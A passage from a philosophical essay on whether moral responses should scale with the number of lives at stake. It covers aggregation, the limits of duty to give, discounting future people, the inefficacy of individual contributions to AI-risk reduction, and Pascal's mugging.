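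In Arthur's case, each citizen gains very little. The result may differ for a policy that cuts everyone's risk of dying in an AI catastrophe from 5 percent to 4 percent. Each of the eight billion people alive would have a claim one hundredth as strong as a claim against certain death, but 20,000 times as strong as each citizen's claim on Arthur. The policy would save 80 million lives in expectation. If the catastrophe would kill either everyone or nobody, the claims are equally strong ex ante and ex post.

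According to Curran, the strength of the claims depends mainly on how much the policy reduces the risk, so a high initial risk does not make them strong. Curran allows that people who face a high risk may deserve some extra priority because their prospects are poor. Here the reduction itself is much larger than in Arthur's case.

The sacrifice test now depends on whether a person may refuse to take a 1 percent risk of death to save a stranger who will otherwise certainly die. For someone with 40 years left to live, accepting the risk reduces life expectancy by almost five months. Harry must cross a fairly dangerous road to save the child, but if cars killed one in every hundred people who crossed, many of us would think him heroic for trying. Few people believe that anyone must donate a kidney to a stranger, although the operation kills far fewer than one in a hundred donors. Donors also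 lose an organ and need time to recover, so the comparison is not exact. Still, it seems that a person may refuse to take a 1 percent risk of death to save a stranger.

The claims then pass the test, but they may still be irrelevant, because Curran presents the test only as a necessary condition. The policy still has a 99 percent chance of saving nobody. Someone who thinks we can add up such claims only if we can reasonably expect to save a life would reject the policy and save a single patient instead. This is very hard to accept when the policy saves 80 million lives in expectation, and the same requirement would leave the city beneath the volcano unprotected. If the claims do count, the policy is more important than saving any smaller number of people for certain.

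Partial aggregation also has to set a threshold for when claims become relevant, somewhere between one in two million and one in a hundred. If the threshold is one in a thousand, a policy that cuts everyone's risk by that much counts as much as preventing eight million certain deaths, while one that cuts it very slightly less counts for nothing against saving one patient. Frick's view avoids this sudden change if the expected number of deaths also matters in its own right. It could then allow Arthur to save ten patients instead of 50 people in expectation, but require a government to save 80 million.

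The right choice can therefore differ between a single donor and a government. Arthur can change the risk only by a tiny amount, so partial aggregation favours the patients. A government that could reduce the risk by a percentage point would have good reason to do so, even if the money could have saved patients. Moreno similarly says that opponents of aggregation can support work against extinction if it has a high enough chance of success. A smaller reduction in risk might be enough if the policy's only cost were slightly higher taxes, because the competing claims would then be much weaker.

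The difference is awkward when many donors could act together. Imagine 20,000 donors, each of whom could save ten patients or reduce a 5 percent risk of extinction by one in two million. If each donor decides alone, all of them should treat patients, and together they will save 200,000 people. If they pool their money, they can reduce the risk by one percentage point and save 80 million people in expectation. As with Horton's merged hospital wards, the right choice depends on whether we treat their decisions as separate or as one.

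## How much may a person leave undone, whatever the number at stake?

Arthur could decline to fund the AI research because his donation would barely change the risk. He could also say, more simply, that the money is his and he has done enough already. Someone who reasons this way can agree that 200,000 deaths are far worse than 2,000. They offer the same sum in both cases because they think they have no duty to give more.

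The limit rests on agent-relative reasons, which depend on who is acting. A parent has a reason to save their own child that strangers do not share, and people have special reasons to look after their own lives and plans. Curran's sacrifice test, which is about the risks a person may refuse to take for a stranger, relied on the same idea.

### Singer's pond and Williams's projects

Peter Singer's *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972) leaves little room for such a limit. Singer argued that we ought to prevent something bad whenever we can do so without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance. Anyone who passes a child drowning in a shallow pond should wade in, even if their clothes get muddy. Singer denied that this duty depends on distance or on how many other people could help. Applied consistently, the principle requires well-off people to keep giving until another gift would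 cause them about as much suffering as it would relieve.

Bernard Williams objected that demands of this kind leave too little room for people's projects. A person's central commitments, perhaps to a family, a craft or a political cause, give them a reason to go on living. Williams thought it unreasonable to require people to drop these commitments whenever something else would do more good, as utilitarianism does. He also doubted that Singer's appeal would persuade anyone, and predicted that it would lead to "a defensive and resentful contraction of concern" (quoted in Pummer, *Whether and Where to Give*).

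Mogensen (2019), in *What does the future ask of us?*, describes David Sobel's reply to the complaint that some moral theories are too demanding. People who make this complaint count what a theory requires people to do but leave out what it requires others to endure. A morality that lets the rich keep their money requires the poor to put up with hunger and disease. Sobel concludes that the complaint assumes what it needs to prove, which is that people have a stronger claim to be left alone than others have to be helped. Many people do believe this when the sacrifice is large, but hardly anyone does when the sacrifice is only muddy clothes.

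### A weight, a share or a cap

Samuel Scheffler proposed a compromise in *The Rejection of Consequentialism* (1982). Each person has a prerogative to give their own interests extra weight. In Mogensen's version, a person has to do whatever maximises

*k × (own wellbeing) + (everyone else's wellbeing)*

where *k* is greater than 1. If *k* is 1,000, a person may refuse any sacrifice that brings other people less than 1,000 times what it costs.

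Liam Murphy instead limits a person's duty to a fair share, which is what each person would have to do if everyone did their part. This share does not grow when others refuse to contribute. Critics object that if two people come across two drowning children and one person walks away, the other should surely save both children.

Both proposals make morality less demanding, but neither supports giving the same amount regardless of the number of victims. The table starts from a person who owes $100 when there are 2,000 victims. It assumes that each victim costs the same to save and that each dollar given is an equal sacrifice.

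| Limit on duty | Owed for 2,000 victims | Owed for 200,000 victims |
|---|---|---|
| Extra weight on one's own interests | $100 | $10,000 |
| Fair share of the total cost | $100 | $10,000 |
| Fixed cap of $100 | $100 | $100 |

Under Scheffler's rule, a hundred times as many victims can justify a sacrifice a hundred times as large, while under Murphy's, the same contributors have to split a cost a hundred times as large. Only a fixed cap produces the same offer for both programmes. Someone who will give at most $100, and thinks even the smaller programme deserves all of it, rightly offers $100 each time. Many people budget roughly this way. Members of Giving What We Can, for example, pledge 10 percent of their income, which depends on what they earn, not on how many people need help.

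But the cap is hard to justify for sums as small as those in the bird study. Williams argued that people should not have to give up what they live for, and the median offer of $25 threatens nobody's life projects. A household might already have given a great deal to other causes, and Pummer allows that the relevant cost may be the total over a whole life. But then the cap has to cover all giving together, and a household with $100 left for every cause in the world would have little reason to spend $80 of it on the smallest programme for waterfowl. Baron and Greene's experiments also counted against the idea that people keep separate mental budgets for particular kinds of goods.

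Suppose a person has reached their cap and could save a million strangers with another $100. Refusing seems monstrous unless they have already sacrificed a great deal. Pummer suggests that people who are very badly off, or who have already borne very large costs for others, are perhaps permitted to refuse any further cost, however much good it would do, but he adds that the vast majority of affluent people do not qualify. For everyone else, a believable limit has to give way when enough lives are at stake, as Scheffler's does, so it cannot excuse ignoring the number of lives.

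### Giving up an arm for one person or a hundred

A person entitled to their cap still has to decide where the $100 goes. Pummer imagines two runaway trains, one heading for a single stranger and the other for a hundred. A bystander can stop either train, but not both, by putting an arm on the track and losing it. Pummer assumes that nobody has to give up an arm, even for a hundred people. But a bystander who does give one up should save the hundred. The general principle is that it is wrong to do something much worse than an alternative that requires no greater sacrifice, if other things are equal.

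A donor with a $100 cap is in the same position when asked to give $100 to each of two programmes. The cap is a reason not to give $101, but not a reason to fund the programme that saves 2,000 people instead of the one that saves 200,000. The same applies to a much-cited comparison in which $40,000 can pay either to train one guide dog in the United States or to restore the sight of 2,000 people in Africa through surgery for trachoma, an eye infection.

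Pummer has asked at least 300 people about the opposite view, that anyone free to keep their money is also free to give it to whichever charity they like, and about half found it plausible. The philosopher Jeff McMahan asks how the only person who has done wrong could be the only one who has done any good. Pummer answers that whether an act is wrong can depend on the alternatives. Saving one person would be admirable if it were the only way to help. When the other track is also an option, saving the one means refusing to do far more good without any further sacrifice.

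Some people would reply that the money is theirs. Pummer points out that ownership does not excuse someone for failing to save a life with $1,000 if, because they enjoy helping, they would be no worse off. It is then hard to see how ownership could excuse using $1,000 to save one person instead of a hundred people.

Pummer leaves room for attachment, because "cost" includes losses to a person's projects and relationships as well as to their comfort. A donor who cares deeply about blindness may give to a blindness charity even if another cause would do slightly more good. A faint preference excuses much less. If saving the hundred meant losing an arm and getting a mild sore throat, it would still be wrong for the bystander to save the one instead. Attachment to a cause also cannot justify choosing a much less effective charity for that same cause. The programmes in the bird study protected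 the same kinds of birds by the same method, so someone who loves birds has more reason to support the largest.

### The all-or-nothing problem

Joe Horton noticed that this view has an awkward consequence. Suppose a person can save two children or only one of them, and would lose both arms in either rescue. It seems permissible to save neither child but wrong to save just one. A person who is not going to save both should then apparently save neither, letting a child die to avoid doing wrong. By the same reasoning, a donor who refuses to fund the larger bird programme should keep the money instead of funding the smaller one.

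Horton's solution is that people willing to make the sacrifice lose their permission to do nothing. They ought to save both children, and if they won't, they ought to save one. In *All or nothing but if not all next best or nothing*, Pummer proposes conditional permissions instead. Saving only one child is wrong, but given that the rescuer is not going to save both, it is permissible to save one or neither.

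The two solutions differ over a donor who is set on a weak charity. Horton would tell them to go ahead if they will not choose a better one, while Pummer would let them keep the money. Pummer also suggests that a person may be acting wrongly if they keep the money only to avoid being accused of giving badly, when they could have given well for the same amount. Neither philosopher thinks that a limit on how much people must give excuses choosing the smaller rescue.

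### Spending other people's money

A limit on a person's duty does not change how bad an outcome is, just as a limited budget does not. Someone who is allowed to stop giving at $100 still has no reason to think that 200,000 deaths are only a little worse than 2,000. A government also cannot rank disasters by what households are willing to give up.

Officials have much weaker prerogatives than donors, because the money they spend is not their own. A minister who chooses the larger of two equally expensive programmes makes no great personal sacrifice. Taxpayers' own projects may limit how much a government should raise from them, but once it has the money, those projects give it no reason to save fewer people. Officials do have special duties to the people they serve, so a health minister may put residents ahead of foreigners, but this cannot justify saving 2,000 residents when the same budget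 would save 200,000.

In *Longtermist Political Philosophy*, Schmidt and Barrett (2023) argue that the standard case for longtermism may be more robust for institutions than for individuals. Officials have weak prerogatives, which is a good reason to expect this.

### Children, grandchildren and strangers

Partiality might also justify caring less about people the later they live. Economists express this preference as a yearly rate, *δ*, at which the weight on people's wellbeing falls. William Nordhaus used 1.5 percent in work on climate change. Nicholas Stern used 0.1 percent, and only to allow for the chance that humanity would die out before those people lived. Most moral philosophers side with Stern because they think a person's date of birth does not affect how much they matter.

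In *‘The only ethical argument for positive 𝛿’?*, Mogensen replies that people care more about a spouse than about strangers without thinking that strangers matter less. The next generation are our children, nieces and nephews, and later generations are increasingly distant relatives. Mogensen calls the resulting view discounting for kinship.

Derek Parfit objected that special relationships make no difference when we inflict grave harms. Mogensen finds this hard to believe. It may be permissible to divert a runaway trolley from five people towards one, but much less so if that person is your own child.

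Parfit's other objection is more important for extinction. Kinship adds to the concern we owe everybody, so as it fades, our concern should fall to the level we owe a stranger and no further. Under a constant rate, it keeps falling. At 1.5 percent a year, the weight on people living 500 years from now is 1/1,710, and after 1,000 years it is about one in three million. Anyone who used kinship to justify the first figure would also have to value one of their own people above 1,710 strangers alive today, which Mogensen considers excessive clan loyalty. Mogensen accepts that the rate must decline and thinks it plausible that the weight should never drop below 1/500.

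The distant future remains important even if each future person counts for only 1/500 as much as a person alive now. If Earth stays habitable for a billion years, as Bostrom assumes, at least 10^16 people could still live. At that weight, they would count as much as 20 trillion people alive now, which is 2,500 times the present population. Someone who thinks that preventing a happy life is no loss can reject this calculation, but that objection doesn't depend on kinship.

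Kinship seems to vary from person to person, so it is unclear how it could guide a decision by humanity as a whole. Mogensen answers with a case in which two parents, Hiroko and Nadezhda, can save two people from drowning only if they work together. Each parent's child is drowning, and so is a stranger. Neither parent has a personal reason to prefer the other's child to the stranger, but together they have most reason to save both children. People alive today may likewise share a reason to favour the next generation when they act together, and Mogensen lists risks from AI among the problems that call for this.

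Riedener, in *Authenticity, Meaning and Alienation*, defends partiality for a different reason, arguing that caring as much about far-future people as about our contemporaries would make our lives less authentic and less meaningful. Riedener still thinks it plausible that we should do much more for the far future than we do now.

### When the stakes are astronomical

Scheffler's prerogative offers little protection once future people count in full. With 10^16 lives at stake, cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point saves 100 million lives in expectation. Mogensen infers that a person may refuse to die for a slightly larger reduction only if they value their own life at more than 100 million times a stranger's. If only the eight billion people alive today count, the same reduction saves 80 lives in expectation, and the person would need to value their own life at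 only a little over 80 times a stranger's.

Asking people to do only their fair share does not reliably lighten the burden either. In a simple growth model that Mogensen uses, investments earn 4 percent, the risk of extinction is 0.1 percent in each period, and a given percentage rise in consumption is equally valuable to rich and poor. Each generation should then save about 97 percent of what it produces. The share is so high because later generations will keep the savings invested. If one of them were going to spend everything, people today could keep much more for themselves. Full compliance therefore makes the burden heavier here, whereas it makes the burden of relieving poverty lighter.

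Preventing an AI disaster differs from saving for posterity because the amount of useful work to fund may be limited. If that work cost $100 billion a year, the richest billion people would each owe $100 a year. Their share would be the same whether the disaster threatened a tenth of humanity or all of it, provided prevention cost the same. So a person could reasonably give the same amount to prevent either disaster. If they could help prevent only one, they should still choose to prevent extinction.

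None of these limits covers people who create the danger. Pummer's argument is about whom to help, and he sets aside charities that cause harm. A company that builds an AI system that might kill everyone exposes other people to a risk for its own benefit, which goes beyond declining to make a sacrifice. Shelly Kagan objected that Scheffler's weight, taken alone, would permit killing for personal gain. If *k* is 1,000, a person could kill a stranger for a benefit worth slightly more than a thousandth of a life. A defensible prerogative therefore needs a separate rule against harming others.

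### What the giver would lose

In the bird study, partial reasons competed with the rescue, because the household could not spend the same money on itself. But human extinction would kill the household too. A policy that cuts the risk by one percentage point adds almost ten months to the life expectancy of a child with 80 years left, so even people who care only about their own families have a strong reason to want it.

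Individuals have much less reason to pay on their own to lower the risk of an AI catastrophe. A donation that lowers the risk by a millionth of a percentage point gives a donor with 40 years left about 13 more seconds of life in expectation. Partiality can also favour taking the risk. A parent whose child will die without a new treatment may want AI research to go faster, even if that makes a catastrophe more likely.

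Families are only part of what people would lose. Mogensen, in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, notes that billions of people will die anyway, many of them horribly, and that the key difference seems to be whether others survive them. Scheffler, in *Death and the Afterlife*, asks readers to suppose that they will live out their natural lives but that everyone on Earth will die thirty days after their own deaths. He asks whether scientists would still look for a cure for cancer and whether couples would still want children. In another version, humanity becomes infertile and nobody dies early. According to *After the Meteor Strike*, a review in the London Review of Books, Scheffler expects either discovery to cause "profound dismay" and drain much of life of its meaning. He concludes that in some respects the existence of people not yet born matters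 more to us than our own survival.

If Scheffler is right, the projects that Williams wanted to protect often depend on humanity's survival. A cancer researcher who refuses to give to AI safety because the research needs all their money is relying on there being future patients. Some projects, such as friendship or playing music, would be less affected by news of humanity's coming extinction. Scheffler's prediction that people would be dismayed by that news also doesn't prove that they should be. But many people would find that their own commitments give them a reason to prevent extinction.

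Frick (2017), in *On the survival of humanity*, offers a less personal reason for wanting humanity to survive, which is that humanity is valuable for its own sake (it has "final value") and sustaining it is the fitting response. Frick contrasts this with wanting humanity to survive in order to maximise the number of happy lives. Neither Frick's reason nor Scheffler's obviously grows with the number of future people. The cancer researcher needs some future patients, but not 10^16 of them. A person can thus have a strong reason to prevent extinction while responding weakly to how many people would live in the future.

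Elizabeth Finneron-Burns takes a narrower view, based on Scanlon's contractualism. She rejects two possible reasons why extinction would be wrong: that it would prevent many people from being born, and that it would end civilisation and rational life. She accepts two others, the pain and death of existing people and the psychological trauma they would suffer. On this view, extinction might wrong nobody if everyone freely chose not to have children and nobody suffered as a result, but it would be wrong for an AI system to kill eight billion people.

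*On the Wrongness of Human Extinction* (Beard and Kaczmarek 2019) replies to both Finneron-Burns and Frick that merely possible people may have claims to exist. If they do, extinction wrongs far more people than it kills. The dispute affects how much a government should spend on preventing extinction, but someone who sides with Finneron-Burns still has reason to protect their own life, their family's lives and everyone else's.

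## Does a small causal share make one person's contribution pointless?

A person can have good reason to want humanity to survive and still see no point in giving $100 towards it, because the result depends on governments, companies and millions of other people. Philosophers call this the inefficacy problem, in which a group's actions together make a large difference but each member's action seems to make none. If individual contributions achieve nothing, it makes sense to ignore the number of victims, since a gift that does nothing for 2,000 people does nothing for 200,000 either.

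### Drops in a bucket

People tend to feel less obliged to help when they can save only a few of many victims. The philosopher Peter Unger called this futility thinking. Bartels and Burnett (2011), in *A Group Construal Account of Drop-in-the-Bucket Thinking*, tested whether this tendency depends on seeing the victims as a single mass.

In one experiment, 30 students compared pairs of rescue programmes on a computer. In one pair, a scarce antibiotic could save 14 of 17 people exposed to anthrax in one city or 15 of 175 in another. Small figures representing the people moved onto the screen either together or separately from different directions. The figures always ended up in the same rows, so all the students saw the same picture when they chose. On a scale from 0 (a strong preference for saving more people) to 1 (a strong preference for saving the larger share), students who saw the figures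 move together averaged 0.56, and those who saw them move separately averaged 0.34.

In a second experiment, 50 students rated how far each choice was morally required or forbidden, on a scale where +100 favoured the larger share and −100 the larger number. The average rating was 9 after joint movement and −13 after separate movement. The movement most influenced students who said the subject touched their core moral convictions.

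The way figures move across a screen doesn't affect how many people a programme saves, so these judgments are hard to defend as a response to evidence. However, both samples were small, and grouping can also make people more generous. Smith, Faro and Burson (2013), in *More for the Many*, found that people donated more to children in need when the children were a family, and more to endangered animals shown moving in unison. The two results may be compatible, because a donor can hope to help a whole family, while Bartels and Burnett's students compared saving most of one group with saving a small part of another.

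### Children out of reach

Västfjäll, Slovic and Mayorga (2015), in *Pseudoinefficacy*, studied a related kind of discouragement, in which people feel worse about helping someone after learning of others they cannot help. They gave 94 Swedish students 70 kronor each and invited them to donate some of it to Save the Children. Students who read about one child, either a girl or a boy, gave 26.5 kronor on average. Students who read about both, and learned that the money would go to one of them, gave 20.2. The second group may have given less because they did not know which child they would be helping. The article describes real coins and envelopes but later calls the donations hypothetical.

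The later experiments removed the uncertainty about which child would benefit, but most measured the warm glow people expected to feel, not money. In the largest, 543 Americans rated this glow from 0 to 100. Helping one child scored 54.9 when the child appeared alone, 50.8 beside one child they could not help, and 47.1 beside six such children. But the glow from helping two children did not fall when people first saw them beside a third they could not help.

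In another experiment, unpleasant pictures unrelated to the children, such as one of a shark, also reduced the warm glow, while neutral shapes did not. This suggests that a bad feeling from one source spoils a good feeling from another, which is no reason to think that the help achieves less. Västfjäll and colleagues add a second child to Singer's pond, drowning too far away for anyone to reach, but the first child is still just as worth saving.

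It is less clear that these feelings reduce donations. *Whoever Saves One Life Saves the World*, a 2014 manuscript by the same researchers (Västfjäll, Slovic and Mayorga), describes two donation experiments that are not in the published article. In one, 662 students saw a child they could help and six they could not, and said how much of an imaginary $25 they would give. The 203 who said the six discouraged them offered $9.45 on average, compared with $14.24 from the 190 who said the six made them want to help more. But the researchers grouped students by their stated motives, so the groups may have differed in generosity from the start. In the other experiment, some people learned that other donors had already helped the six. Discouraged people gave more in that case, but there was no reliable difference in donations overall.

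The research also built on a 2007 study by Small, Loewenstein and Slovic, in which people gave much less to a starving girl when they learned that she was one of millions. FORRT's replication database lists one attempt to repeat the study, under *Sympathy and callousness*. Maier and colleagues made that attempt in 2024 and found no sign that people give more to an identified victim. So discouragement seems to affect some people some of the time, but its effect is too uncertain to explain flat responses in general.

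### Parfit's water cart

A contribution can feel futile even when it isn't. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) described several mistakes in what he called moral mathematics, including ignoring small chances and ignoring effects that are too small to notice. In one of his examples, a thousand wounded men lie thirsty in the desert, and a thousand other people each have a pint of water they can pour into a cart, to be shared equally among the men. Each pint gives each man an extra thousandth of a pint, which he would not notice. But anyone who keeps their pint leaves the men with a pint less between them, and if everyone did so, the men would have nothing to drink.

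Parfit also warned against the opposite mistake of crediting each helper with an equal share of the result. In his example, a hundred miners are trapped underground, and the weight of four people on a platform will lift them out. You could join three others on the platform, or go elsewhere and save ten people by yourself. A fifth person is ready to take your place. If each of the four rescuers counts as saving 25 miners, joining the other three looks better than saving ten people. But if you go elsewhere, the miners and the ten people all survive. The relevant measure is the difference between what happens if you act and what happens if you do not.

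That test needs care when several people act at once. Suppose two people shoot a third at the same moment, and either bullet would have killed him. Each can truthfully say that the victim would have died anyway. Parfit concluded that an act that makes no difference by itself can still be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm.

### One chance in a million

Kagan (2011), drawing heavily on Parfit's chapter, argued that contributions which seem to make no difference usually have a small chance of making a large one. Suppose a butcher orders another crate of 25 chickens whenever the previous 25 have sold. Most purchases change nothing, but one in every 25 causes the farm to kill 25 more birds. A customer who does not know how many the butcher has sold has a one in 25 chance of causing 25 deaths. That is one death in expectation, the same as if every purchase killed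 one chicken.

The same reasoning applies to rescues. Suppose *N* people are considering whether to join an effort that will save *L* lives if enough of them take part. If each is equally likely to be the one whose contribution decides the result, each saves

*(1/N) × L = L/N*

lives in expectation. Suppose a million people could together cut the risk of human extinction by one percentage point, which is worth 80 million lives. Each contributor then saves 80.

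The result does not require a threshold. If every contribution lowers the risk by the same amount, each lowers it by a millionth of a percentage point, which again comes to 80 lives. Each person's share is only a millionth, but dismissing it for that reason ignores the size of the total.

Curran's objection to adding up small claims would still apply, but it accepts that the contribution has an effect.

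### When helpers multiply with victims

Under the formula, a small causal share does justify a flat response if the number of helpers grows in proportion to the number of victims, because each helper's expected effect then stays the same.

| Victims | Helpers | Expected lives saved by each helper |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1,000 | 2 |
| 200,000 | 100,000 | 2 |
| 200,000 | 1,000 | 200 |

Someone who gives the same amount to a small disaster with 1,000 helpers and a large one with 100,000 may be judging their own effect correctly. Similarly, a national election affects ten times as many people in a country ten times as large, but each vote is about a tenth as likely to decide it if the result is hard to predict. Citizens of large and small countries therefore have roughly equal reason to vote. This argument is about how much a person achieves, whereas a fair share limits how much they have to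 do.

The bird study does not fit this pattern, because its questionnaires gave no indication that more households would pay for the larger programme. Each household's share of the birds saved would therefore have been a hundred times as large with the larger programme. A government choosing between two programmes cannot use this defence either, because it has to compare the total number of lives each would save.

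Human extinction threatens ten times as many living people as a disaster that kills a tenth of them, and ten times as many people have a personal reason to help prevent it. But *N* counts only the people who actually take part. If the same million people would work to prevent either disaster and would reduce its probability equally, each of them saves ten times as many lives by working to prevent extinction.

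### Far from the threshold

Kagan's argument assumes that each person is about as likely as any other to make the decisive contribution. Budolfson (2018) argues in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism* that this is often false. Businesses keep spare stock and throw some of it away, so they can absorb small changes in demand. One customer's chance of changing an order may then be far below one in 25, even though customers as a group determine how many chickens the farm kills.

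How much a small causal share matters depends on what a person knows. Suppose the effort to reduce the risk of extinction succeeds only if at least half of the million people join. One person's choice decides the result if exactly 499,999 others join.

| What the person believes about the others | Chance of being decisive | Expected lives saved by joining |
|---|---|---|
| Any share of them, from none to all, is equally likely to join | 1 in 1 million | 80 |
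| Between 45 and 55 percent will join, with every share in that range equally likely | 1 in 100,000 | 800 |
| Each will join or not as if by tossing a coin | 1 in 1,250 | 64,000 |
| Between 60 and 80 percent will join | Practically zero | Practically none |

The familiar figure of 80 thus comes from assuming that a person knows almost nothing about what others will do. Budolfson is right that nobody can take that figure for granted, but there may not be a buffer, and a person who knows that the result will be close has far more reason to join than the average suggests. If people know that the number joining will be far above or far below the threshold, the defence succeeds, and anyone who wants to save lives should put their effort elsewhere. A buffer can also disappear if many people rely on it. If 600,000 people are going to join and a fifth of them stay at home because they aren't needed,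 the effort fails.

### Effects too small to notice

Some harms seem to have no threshold. In Parfit's best-known case, which the New Statesman retells, a thousand torturers have a thousand victims. Each torturer turns every victim's dial by one of its thousand steps. No victim can feel the difference one step makes, but by the end of the day all of them are in agony.

Kagan replies that there must be a decisive step even here. If we ask a victim after every step how much it hurts, the answer must change at some point, since the last answer differs from the first. Each torturer therefore risks being the one who changes it. The philosopher Julia Nefsky disputes this in a reply to Kagan. If there is no precise fact about where mild pain becomes severe, there may be no single step that takes the victim from one to the other, and so no chance that any torturer takes that step. The victim's answer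 might also change at some step even though the pain feels the same as before.

A simpler response is that pain can get worse by less than a person can detect. If a thousand steps together produce agony, each must add, on average, a thousandth of the increase in pain, whether or not anyone feels the change. Shrader-Frechette (1987), in *Parfit and Mistakes in Moral Mathematics*, raises the problem using the Chernobyl explosion and the toxic leak at Bhopal, which also left many people with slight harms that they supposedly could not perceive. A regulator who ignored every undetectable harm could approve any total amount of pollution, provided each dose was small enough.

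In the remaining cases, the result is overdetermined because enough other people have already acted. Nefsky argues that someone can help bring about a result without making a difference to it, provided there is a real possibility that it will fail for lack of such contributions. Gunnemyr and Touborg (2023) develop a similar idea for blame in *You Just Didn't Care Enough*. On their account, a real process must connect a cause to its effect, and the cause must make the effect more secure. An extra signature on a petition that already has enough could meet both conditions by protecting the petition in case officials reject some of the others. These accounts explain why a contributor is more than a bystander, but they give little guidance on how much to contribute. When failure is almost impossible, the reason to help is also weak.

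### A Sunday drive

The longest dispute about small shares is over climate change. In *It's Not My Fault* (2005), the philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong imagined driving a car that uses a lot of fuel on a Sunday for fun. He found no moral principle that clearly forbids this, because one drive is neither necessary nor sufficient for any of the harm climate change does. He thought people should instead press their governments to act.

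One answer is to work out the average harm. Gesang, in *Utilitarianism and Heuristics*, discusses the formula *(d/e) × h*, where *d* is a person's emissions, *e* is the total that causes climate change and *h* is the total harm. Gesang points out that this is not an expected value, because it ignores how probable each effect is. The average is a good estimate of the harm a drive does only if an extra tonne of emissions does about as much harm as the others. This is roughly true for warming, since global temperature rises almost in proportion to the total carbon dioxide people have emitted.

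John Broome argues in *Against Denialism* that even a Sunday drive makes a difference, and that its expected effect is harmful. He says the atmosphere is so unstable that a small puff of gas eventually changes the weather across the world, so the drive will cause some storms and prevent others. Bakshi (2023) rejects Broome's case in *Against Broome's "Against Denialism"*. The instability alone does not show that the drive is harmful in expectation. If a drive is as likely to prevent a hurricane as to cause one, these effects cancel out in expectation, and the argument again depends on the slight warming the drive causes.

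The effect of a donation to AI safety is less predictable than the effect of carbon dioxide on temperature. A technique it funds might remove a whole class of failures, or a laboratory might never adopt it. The average effect of past donations is therefore weak evidence about the next one, so a donor has to ask what the particular project would do with more money.

### Eleven hundred signatures

Responsibility for AI is much more concentrated than responsibility for the climate. A few companies train the most capable systems, and a few governments could restrict them. If five governments were equally likely to have the deciding vote on an agreement that cut the risk of extinction by one percentage point, each would save 16 million lives in expectation by voting for it. So the small-share defence fails for a head of government or the chief executive of a leading laboratory. It is most plausible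 for ordinary citizens, and less so for the companies' employees.

On July 28, 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Suppose, for illustration, that the letter raised the chance of an effective agreement by one percentage point, and that the agreement would cut the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points. The letter would then save 80,000 lives in expectation, or about 73 for each of 1,100 signatures.

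Dividing the total equally among the signers repeats the mistake about the miners, because the letter would have had nearly the same influence with one signature fewer. If its influence grew with the square root of the number of signatures, the last signature would add about half the average, or 36 lives. Even if the last signature added only a hundredth of the average, signing would save about 0.7 lives in expectation, for a few minutes' work and some risk to a career. Early signatures may add more than the average, since they show hesitant colleagues that others are willing to sign.

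### If a rival would do it anyway

An employee of an AI company may also think resigning would achieve nothing, because the company would hire someone else. Bernard Williams described a similar case in 1973. George, a chemist who needs work, is offered a job in research on chemical and biological weapons, which he opposes. If he refuses, a more enthusiastic chemist will take the job. Utilitarianism seems to imply that George should accept, but Williams thought this conclusion gave too little weight to George's commitments.

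Even someone who looks only at results has to compare the employee with the likely replacement. A resignation does little if an equally good candidate is waiting, but it can slow a company down if the person's skills are rare. A safety researcher's resignation can also do harm if somebody less careful takes over.

Companies use the same argument on a larger scale when they say that a rival would build a dangerous system if they did not. Suppose a company's next system would add one percentage point to the risk of extinction, and a rival is 95 percent likely to build an equally dangerous one if the company holds back. Holding back then lowers the risk by only a twentieth of a percentage point, but that still saves four million lives in expectation.

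The argument is stronger if the rival is more reckless. If the rival's system would add 1.5 percentage points, holding back leads to an expected increase of 0.95 × 1.5, or about 1.43 points, which is worse than the one point from going ahead. In general, a company reduces the risk by holding back only if

*q × r < s*

where *q* is the chance that a rival takes its place, *r* is the risk from the rival's system and *s* is the risk from its own. With these figures, *q* would have to be below two thirds. But a company that wants to go ahead has an obvious motive to overestimate both *q* and *r*, and the leading companies cannot all be more careful than one another.

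The calculation also assumes that the rival acts only if the company does not. If the rival will release its system either way, the company's own system may add a second danger, which holding back would remove. When each company goes ahead because it expects the other to, they resemble the two people who shoot at the same moment. An international agreement of the kind the employees asked for could change this. If each company could check that the others had stopped, a company that stopped would no longer be leaving its place to a rival.

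## Should a claim about enormous stakes be believed less because the stakes are enormous?

The estimates of what a signature or a resignation might achieve were based on an assumed size for the danger. In practice somebody has to provide that figure, and people who want money or attention have a reason to give a large one. Someone who responds little to a claim of enormous stakes may not believe it. They can accept that lives count equally and add up, but reject the number in the claim.

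### The man in the alley

In *Pascal's mugging*, Bostrom (2009) imagines a mugger who has forgotten his gun and tries to talk Blaise Pascal out of his wallet. The mugger offers to return the next day with ten times the money in it. Pascal gives him a one in a thousand chance of keeping his word, so the mugger raises the offer to 2,000 times. Pascal sensibly replies that this promise is much less credible, since the mugger probably doesn't have that much money.

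The mugger then claims to have magical powers and asks Pascal how likely he is to keep any promise of happiness, however generous. Pascal says one in 10 quadrillion. The money in the wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal, so the mugger promises him 1,000 quadrillion happy days in exchange. Pascal hands over the wallet because the promise is worth 100 happy days in expectation and he gives up only one.

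When the offer was money, Pascal believed larger promises less. When it was happiness, he accepted one probability for promises of every size. Suppose instead that the chance of the mugger delivering *N* days is *c/N*, where *c* is a constant. The expected value is then

*(c/N) × N = c*

however much he promises. If the probability falls faster than this, a larger promise deserves a smaller response. If it falls more slowly, a large enough promise still wins, and Pascal is back with the problem of fanaticism. Doubt could therefore justify a completely flat response without any ceiling on value, provided that belief should fall fast enough.

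Credibility would have to fall very fast as the stakes rise to explain the bird study. People offered 1.1 times as much to save a hundred times as many birds, so they would have had to find the larger number about 90 times less credible. But saving 200,000 birds from a flock of 8.5 million is not hard to believe. The Norwegians who doubted that an oil spill was certain thought the largest spill was only half as likely as the smallest, although it would foul 80 times as much coast.

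### Shrinking an estimate

In *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed a way to calculate how far belief should fall. Karnofsky compares a restaurant that averages 5 stars over three reviews with one that averages 4.75 over 200. Most people would trust the second rating more. The website BeerAdvocate adjusts for small numbers of reviews by adding ten imaginary reviews to each beer's real ones, all at the site's average score of 3.66. By that formula, the first restaurant would score 3.97 and the second 4.70.

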